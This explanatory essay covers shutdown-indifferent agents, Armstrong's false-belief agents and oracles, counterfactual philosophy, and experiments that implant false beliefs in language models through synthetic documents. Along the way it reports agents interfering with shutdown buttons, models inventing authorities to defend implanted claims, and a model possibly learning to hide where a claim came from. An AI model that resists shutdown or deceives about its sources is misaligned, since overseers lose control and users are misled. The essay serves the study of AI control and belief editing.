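Thornley proves that this pattern of preferences, together with some further conditions, leads the agent to maximise expected utility while ignoring how likely each length of life is. Roughly, it works out its expected utility given each length and combines the results with weights that its actions can't change. Take an agent that makes 10 paperclips per step, and can spend its first step making a shutdown at step 3 much less likely:

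| | Paperclips if shut down at step 3 | Paperclips if it runs for 10 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Leave the button alone | 30 | 100 |
| Interfere with the button first | 20 | 90 |

Interfering is worse for either length, so the agent leaves the button alone whatever the weights are.

The lottery device is still a problem if the agent calculates these expected utilities by conditioning. The ticket has won given a long life, and the agent has lost only the price of the ticket given a short one. The agent therefore buys the ticket and builds the device, unless it supposes each length of life by intervention, as in causal indifference. An agent that ignores the true odds of a shutdown will also accept bad bets on when the shutdown will come.

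A more general objection is that an agent with gaps in its preferences can make a series of trades that leaves it worse off. Suppose the agent can swap a long life with five paperclips for a short life with three, and then swap that for a long life with four. It has no preference against either swap, but it ends up with one fewer paperclip than it started with. The usual answer is to add a rule that the agent never takes an option worse than one it has already given up. The agent then refuses the second swap, but designers also have to train it to follow the rule.

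Thornley and colleagues have tested the training method on simple agents that collect coins in small grid worlds and can press a button to delay their shutdown. To discourage agents from always choosing the same length of life, the reward for coins shrinks each time they repeat a recent choice. The agents learned to collect coins effectively for each length and to choose between lengths almost at random. The reward can therefore produce the intended behaviour in a setting where agents cannot build a device, write a successor or make a bet.

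## Whether one false belief stays confined

Armstrong imagines an agent that assigns probability zero to anyone ever assassinating President Kennedy. Conditioning can never raise a probability of zero, so no evidence will change the agent's mind. If it had run the president's security in Dallas, it would have sent the Secret Service agents home, because it would have seen no possible assassination for them to prevent.

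After the shooting, the agent accounts for the evidence by deciding that someone faked the films, that the witnesses are deluded, and that the body belongs to a twin or an actor. It even counts other people's conspiracy theories as part of the plot, because in all of them somebody killed Kennedy.

The agent then investigates and finds no evidence of a conspiracy. It reasons that conspirators who have faked the evidence this well will probably keep doing so, and it stops expecting anyone to confess. If it investigates thoroughly enough, it may give up on the conspiracy and instead accept a miracle, in which Oswald fired and missed, and at the same instant an unrelated natural cause gave the president what looked like a bullet wound. The agent searches for other miracles, finds none, and concludes that this one will never be repeated. By then, its predictions about the future are almost the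 same as everyone else's.

### From conspiracy to miracle

An invented example shows how long this might take. Suppose the agent has two explanations left. If there was a conspiracy, each check of the evidence has a probability of 0.1 of exposing it. If there was a miracle, there is nothing to expose. The agent starts out considering the miracle a million times less likely. Each check that exposes nothing multiplies the odds in favour of the conspiracy by 0.9, so after n such checks the odds are

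1,000,000 × 0.9ⁿ to 1

These odds are 1.01 to 1 after 131 checks but fall to 0.91 to 1 after 132, making the miracle the more likely explanation.

| Checks without exposure | Probability of a conspiracy | Chance that the next check exposes one |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99.9999% | 10% |
| 100 | 96.4% | 9.6% |
| 132 | 47.7% | 4.8% |
| 150 | 12.0% | 1.2% |
| 200 | 0.07% | 0.007% |

Someone who accepts that the assassination happened expects no check to expose a fake. After 200 checks, the agent's forecast for the next check differs from that person's by less than one in ten thousand, although the two still disagree completely about what happened in Dallas.

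The calculation leaves out the middle of Armstrong's story, where the agent comes to believe in an ever more competent conspiracy. Suppose a perfect conspiracy, which no check can expose, is also possible but starts out a thousand times less likely than the careless one. It overtakes the careless one after 66 checks. The miracle never overtakes the perfect conspiracy, because under either one every check finds nothing, so the odds between them stay at a thousand to one. The agent comes to believe in Armstrong's miracle only if it considers every undetectable conspiracy even less likely than a miracle. Its predictions become normal either way, but sooner if it can believe in a perfect conspiracy.

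The false belief can still affect decisions that depend on the past itself. If Oswald had lived to stand trial, a juror with the agent's beliefs could have predicted every piece of testimony and still voted to acquit him of murder, because the juror believed he missed. But designers who hope to use a false belief to control an agent permanently should expect the belief's influence to weaken, even if the agent never gives it up.

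### Scrambling points

Armstrong calls the supposed miracle a scrambling point, a chance event after which different pasts lead to the same future. For example, Kennedy was assassinated in one past and not in the other, but either way the world afterwards looks as if he was. The agent's false belief therefore changes its view of the past but not its expectations of the future.

An oracle that disbelieves in readers needs the reverse. If it supposes that nobody will read its answer, it should expect a different future, since nobody will act on the answer. It should not draw any conclusions about what has already happened. In symbols, for an earlier event B,

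P(B | nobody reads the answer) ≈ P(B)

while the probabilities of later events are free to change.

This can go wrong if answers go unread for more than one reason. In another invented example, a random device erases one answer in a thousand. A disaster also hits the oracle's users once in ten thousand questions, and then nobody is there to read the answer. The probability that an answer goes unread is 0.0001 + 0.9999 × 0.001, or about 0.0011, so

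P(disaster | nobody reads the answer) = 0.0001 / 0.0011 ≈ 9%

An oracle that assumes its answer will go unread therefore acts as if the chance of a disaster were one in eleven instead of one in ten thousand. If asked about next year's profits, it may give a very gloomy forecast. As in the faulty bridge example, conditioning on a rare event raises the probability of the event's unusual causes.

The designers can avoid this by having the oracle suppose that the random device erased the answer, rather than that nobody read it. The device works independently of everything that came before, so the probability of a disaster stays at one in ten thousand. This is why Armstrong's designs use noisy wires, quantum events and chaotic processes. Each is meant to act as a scrambling point, so that the oracle can suppose an unusual result without changing its beliefs about earlier events. The design fails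 if the oracle can predict the device. It might then work out that an erasure would have required different weather last week, for example, and adjust its other beliefs to match.

The oracle's requirement is also harder to meet than the Kennedy agent's. The Kennedy agent needs only one explanation of how its false past could have led to the evidence it sees, and in a sufficiently complicated and random world it will eventually find one. The oracle's designers have to make sure that its expectations are the same for every past it might realistically consider.

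An oracle that really believed no one could read its answer is in the same position as the Kennedy agent once someone reads it. Designers can reset an oracle after each question, but an agent that has to keep working would need to explain what it had seen, unless its designers had changed its values and left its beliefs accurate.

### Lewis's small miracles

English has different constructions for these two kinds of supposition. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy contrasts "If Oswald didn't kill Kennedy, someone else did" with "If Oswald hadn't killed Kennedy, someone else would've." The first can be true while the second is false, for instance if Oswald acted alone. Someone reasoning in the first way keeps the evidence that Kennedy was killed and revises the history behind it, as the Kennedy agent does. Someone reasoning in the second way works out how events would have gone from a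 changed starting point, as the oracle must.

David Lewis tried to explain why the second kind of supposition usually leaves the past unchanged. On the account he shares with Stalnaker, what would be true under such a supposition depends on which possible worlds count as most similar to ours. If the laws of nature are deterministic, a world with exactly our past and our laws also has exactly our present, so a world where the supposed event happens instead must differ from ours in its past or its laws. In Lewis's *Counterfactual Dependence and Time's Arrow* (1979), the most similar world keeps our past until shortly before the supposed event, then departs from it through a small miracle, a local violation of our laws. For example, a few neurons might fire differently, and a man who kept his hand still in our world would move it.

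Lewis ranks similarity by four rules, in order of importance:

1. Avoid large, widespread and varied violations of law.
2. Maximise the stretch of space and time that matches our world exactly.
3. Avoid even small, local violations.
4. Give little or no weight to approximate similarity.

He was answering an objection by the philosopher Kit Fine. Suppose it is true that if President Nixon had pressed the nuclear button, there would have been a nuclear war. A world where he presses it and the signal fails seems much more like ours than a world devastated by nuclear war, so a theory based on similarity appears to imply, wrongly, that the statement is false.

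Lewis replies that the failed signal would not make the two worlds match again. Nixon's fingerprint would be on the button, he would remember pressing it, and light reflected from his hand would be travelling out of the window. Removing every trace would take a large and varied miracle, which counts heavily against a world under the first rule. A small second miracle would leave the worlds only approximately similar, which hardly counts. The world with one small miracle and a war is therefore closer.

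This gives an oracle's designers the changed future and intact past they want. It also suggests that scrambling points should be hard to find, because two histories that have separated leave different traces everywhere. Armstrong's agent can find a scrambling point more easily because its two histories only have to match in the things it can check. Armstrong's miracles are also improbable events that the laws of nature allow, whereas Lewis's break those laws.

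Philosophers have criticised Lewis's ranking heavily. In the objection most relevant here, Adam Elga argued in 2001 that a small miracle can also make a world with a different past match ours from then on. Suppose Gretta cracks an egg into a hot pan at 8:00, and by 8:05 it has cooked. If we use the laws of physics to calculate backwards from the exact state of the world at 8:05, the egg uncooks and returns to its shell. This result depends on the precise arrangement of the molecules. After almost any small change to a few of them, the same calculation gives a past where the egg was already in the pan and Gretta never cracked it.

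Joining this strange past to our own future from 8:05 onwards gives a world that contains one small miracle, the nudge, and matches ours exactly for the rest of time. Lewis's rules give no clear reason to prefer a world that matches our past instead, so he can no longer explain why the future, and not the past, would have been different if Gretta hadn't cracked the egg. One common repair is to require that the universe began in a highly ordered state, a requirement that a past like this would almost certainly violate.

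Elga's example is about what makes counterfactuals true, but it also matters for designing an oracle. The laws of motion don't by themselves lead an agent to keep the past fixed. Designers have to specify that separately, either in how they define the event or in the causal model they give the agent.

### Training a language model on a falsehood

Researchers have tested how far a false belief spreads by implanting one in a language model. *Modifying LLM Beliefs with Synthetic Document Finetuning* (Wang, Griffin and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that many later studies use. A language model writes many documents that take a false claim for granted, and the researchers then train another model on them as if they were ordinary web text. The researchers, most of them at the AI company Anthropic, treated a model as believing a claim if it consistently acted as if the claim were true. They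 used the method to give Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku false beliefs about baking cakes, among other things, and their tests suggested that it worked for all but the most implausible claims.

Jan Kulveit, a critic of the method, compared the trained models to party members in Soviet Russia, who learned to repeat *Pravda*'s propaganda when the occasion called for it and may not have believed it. Samuel Marks, one of the researchers, replied that they had told a model about the training and asked it to answer according to what was true, and it still gave the false answers. He accepted that the question was empirical and could go either way.

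Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, tested this more thoroughly by implanting 24 false claims, one at a time, in Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. For each claim, they wrote a description of a world where it was true, with supporting history and consequences. They then generated 40,000 documents of about 500 tokens each (a token is a word or part of one) and mixed in 40,000 ordinary web pages. For comparison, they tried persuasive instructions in the prompt and a technique that directly edits the parts of a network associated with a fact.

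The claims fell into four groups:

| Group | Example |
|---|---|
| Egregious | Gravity follows an inverse cube law |
| Subtle | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air |
| False version of an event the model could know about | The golfer Dustin Johnson turned down a move to LIV Golf in 2022 |
| False version of an event after the model's training data ends | Indonesia withdrew its application to join the BRICS group in January 2025 |

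Slocum and colleagues measured the depth of each belief by checking whether the model used the claim in related tasks, whether it maintained the claim when challenged, and whether its internal activity represented the claim as it did true statements.

### Plausible and implausible claims

Training on documents produced beliefs that held up under most challenges, except when the claims were blatantly false. One test used a prompt stating that the model had just been trained on something false and instructing it to answer from common sense and first principles. In another, a second language model argued against the claim for four turns. Models trained on the more plausible claims usually maintained them, and some tried to persuade their opponent by citing details from the invented documents. Models that had only been given the claim in a prompt often abandoned it, and direct editing did badly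 throughout.

The model trained on the inverse cube law treated the law as true in some tasks but not others. It used the law to solve physics problems, but could identify it as false when shown a text containing it and asked what was wrong.

The best predictor of how well a false claim took hold was the probability the original model assigned to the false answer in a multiple-choice question. Across the 24 claims, this probability accounted for roughly 60% of the variation (r²) on most measures. The model's ratings of each claim's plausibility from 1 to 10 were less predictive. More training partly made up for low plausibility. Between 2,000 and 10,000 documents were typically enough for a claim to take hold, but belief in the egregious claims kept rising with more. For one of these, the rate of belief was 80% after training once on 40,000 documents, but 50% after training repeatedly on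 2,000.

Longer reasoning did not consistently weaken beliefs implanted through training. Slocum and colleagues implanted six false claims in Qwen3-32B, a model that reasons in writing before it answers, and had it write up to about 1,200 tokens of reasoning. The model changed its position while reasoning in at most 10% of cases, tending to move towards the truth on egregious claims and towards the falsehood on plausible ones. Larger models also held the false beliefs at least as strongly as smaller ones. These results are only moderately reassuring about future models, because developers may train them to question their own beliefs, which these models seldom did.

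The strictest test used probes, which are simple classifiers that predict from a model's internal activity whether it represents a statement as true. Ordinary probes, trained on general knowledge, classified most of the implanted claims as true, but not the most egregious ones. Slocum and colleagues then implanted 20 false and 20 true claims in the smaller Llama 3.1 8B and trained probes to distinguish false claims from true ones. They tested each probe on a claim about a topic absent from its training data.

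These probes picked out most of the implanted falsehoods, but missed all the claims about events after the model's training data ended and three of the five about earlier events. The result gives limited support to Kulveit's suspicion for the less plausible claims. The invented documents used more words expressing surprise than ordinary web pages do, so a probe might detect that a claim is unusual without detecting any disbelief.

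### Consequences of the false claim

A false belief is confined if it affects only the agent's beliefs about what would follow if it were true. A false belief that affected no other beliefs would be of little use to an agent. In an example from *What Happens When You Train Models on False Facts?*, an agent that thinks astronomers found a new planet in 2025 should also expect publishers to update astronomy textbooks in 2026.

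By this standard, the implanted beliefs spread partly as they should. Models trained to believe that bakers bake cakes at 450°F instead of 350°F applied the claim in indirectly related tasks. Slocum and colleagues asked them to write code for a smart oven, describe safety rules in commercial kitchens, and estimate a bakery's maintenance budget, which depends on how fast hot ovens wear out. Belief in the inverse cube law also influenced one model's estimate of the chances of finding planets around other stars.

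A model trained on paraphrases of a single text answered direct questions about as well as a model trained on varied documents, but it did much worse on indirect consequences. A belief can therefore seem well established under direct questioning while having little influence on anything else.

Slocum and colleagues wrote a detailed description of each false world, partly to settle what else would be true in it. If gravity followed an inverse cube law, for example, the length of the year might change, or some other mechanism might preserve it. An agent that supposes its program returns a different output faces the same kind of choice about which other facts to keep, but the researchers made theirs in advance.

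Changes in political outlook seem to spread in a similar way. *Understanding LLM generalization through fine-tuning* describes training models on liberal or conservative conversations. The resulting political shift was weaker on questions less similar in meaning to the training conversations, but it still affected the models' behaviour on a test of gender bias.

### Effects that have nothing to do with the claim

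Training a model to believe a false claim can also change it in ways that would make no sense even if the claim were true. Slocum and colleagues trained a model to believe that Relyvrio, a drug for the nerve disease ALS, had performed very well in trials and won unanimous approval. The model then brought up Relyvrio when someone asked for advice about a career in healthcare policy. A person who believed this about the drug could give that advice without mentioning it.

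Including ordinary web pages in the training mix reduced this effect, and so did starting each invented document with a tag. The model saw the tag but never had to predict it. It apparently learned to bring up the subject when it saw the tag and mostly not to otherwise, but it still mentioned the subject somewhat more often than the original model did. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) found in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* that training on a narrow subject also biases a model's internal activity, strongly enough for simple tools to reveal the subject.

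Nutter, Roytburg and colleagues found a more serious side effect, which they call reality drift, in *Pre-training Interventions, Ex Post Facto* (2026). Training models on invented documents made them more inclined to treat unrelated fictional and made-up things as real. The researchers tested this by asking models whether various things were real or fictional, including real ones such as penicillin, famous fictional ones, and names the researchers had made up. In one set of experiments, they trained Qwen3-14B on documents about AI systems with unusual habits, such as promoting themselves, and the probability it gave to Harry Potter being real rose from 1% to 55%.

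They found a smaller drift after implanting five ordinary false claims in the same model. Developers usually train a language model on a vast amount of text first, then teach it to act as an assistant. Nutter and colleagues compared training the finished assistant on the invented documents with a method they call grafting, where they train the earlier version of the model on the documents, record how its internal weights change, and add the same changes to the finished assistant.

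| Qwen3-14B | Belief in the false claims | Separation of real from made-up things | Score on other tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training on the claims | 9.8 | 87.3 | 78.9 |
| Finished assistant, full training | 92.8 | 67.4 | 63.6 |
| Finished assistant, stopped earlier | 84.2 | 60.3 | 66.3 |
| Grafting | 81.8 | 80.5 | 78.1 |

Scores are out of 100. Separation is the average probability the model gives to real things being real, minus the average it gives to made-up things being real. Stopping training early didn't solve the problem, since the resulting model believed the claims about as strongly as the grafted model did but was much worse at telling real things from made-up ones.

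In another experiment, Nutter and colleagues trained a model on documents about an AI that cares about animal welfare, and then trained it to be an assistant. The finished model accepted the documents' inventions as real, but the probability it gave to unrelated made-up things was only 5 points higher than a comparison model's. This suggests that much of the drift comes from retraining a finished assistant, and that a false belief doesn't have to cause it. The evidence is limited because the experiment covered one behaviour in one model, which got far less assistant training than a commercial model does.

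It is also unclear whether the models drift mainly toward believing made-up things or toward doubting real ones. When Nutter and colleagues directly questioned the earlier Qwen models trained on unusual habits, the models treated made-up things as more credible than before. Probes of their internal activity mainly showed real things becoming less credible. After direct training, the probes' average probability for real things fell from 76% to 60%, while their average for made-up things rose only from 45% to 50%. By either measure, the models got worse at distinguishing the two.

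### A belief that depends on the prompt

Another way to confine a false belief is to have the model hold it only when the prompt tells it to. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, tried to train a single model to believe any claim placed in a special tag. They trained Qwen3-8B on documents about many false claims, with each document's claim in the tag before it, then tested the model on claims it had never seen.

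A response counted as a success if the model acted on the claim without mentioning that it came from the prompt. On simple questions, the success rate rose from 9% for the original model to 65% after training on 100 claims and 86% after training on 10,000. The model also applied the claims indirectly. One claim was that New York City is in the Himalayas and is the capital of Canada, and one test question was about the highest-altitude capital in North America.

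At the lowest of the three training speeds tested, the model believed the false claims only when the tag was present. At the two higher speeds, it came to believe them even without the tag. The model trained at the lowest speed also kept most of its ability to tell real things from invented ones, which the models trained on a single claim lost, so this result supports the finding of reality drift.

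Their results agree with the earlier ones that egregious claims are fragile, but differ on claims about events after the end of the training data. These were among the easiest claims to implant in the 2025 study. The model with the tag did worse on them than on most other claims, because it had no information about the events and tended to name the prompt as its source. A model may therefore have trouble presenting a claim as its own knowledge even when the claim contradicts nothing and is easy to implant.

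Sutradhar and Roger also rewarded the model for not mentioning the tag, which raised the success rate further. They note that this may only have taught the model to hide where the claim came from. They found little sign of disbelief in the model's internal activity before or after this step. When challenged, the model still gave up its claims more often than models trained on a single claim did.

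### Models that do not start from a prior

None of these models is the kind of agent Armstrong describes. Training changes what a model writes and infers, but it doesn't set a probability to zero. The Kennedy agent could never give up its belief, but a model can abandon an implanted one when asked the right question. The agent's predictions also return to normal only because it keeps conditioning on new evidence, whereas in these experiments counterevidence appears during a conversation and doesn't change the model's weights.

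Training also differs from conditioning in another way. Slocum and colleagues put a notice at the top of every document saying that it was synthetic and intended to make a language model believe something false. This weakened the model's belief in the egregious claims but had little or no effect on its belief in the others. An ideal Bayesian agent that trusted the notice would have learned nothing about the claim from the document. The false beliefs disappeared across all groups of claims only when the researchers trained the model on conversations in which a prompt told it to pretend that the claim was true.

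Both kinds of system can explain away evidence. During ordinary tasks, Sutradhar and Roger's model sometimes made up authorities to support its claim and dismissed the true account as outdated, much as the Kennedy agent dismissed the films. In both, how stable a belief is does not determine how much it influences behaviour. The reality drift has no counterpart in Armstrong's example, where a false belief affects other beliefs only through their logical and evidential connections.

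The experiments also give little support for using this kind of training to make an oracle believe that nobody reads its answers. To make a claim convincing, researchers surround it with an invented history. One false claim about financial markets came with a fictional researcher, a study from 2018 and an analysis of 14 million trades. When someone asked the trained model to improve a trading program, it cited the researcher and the analysis. Documents claiming that nobody reads an oracle's answers would probably also give reasons, such as a bankrupt owner or an abandoned office, and the oracle might include those in its forecasts. The claim would also be about the model's own situation. For claims of that kind, Sutradhar and Roger measured only changes in behaviour, because they couldn't tell whether the model believed the tag's contents or was just going along with them.
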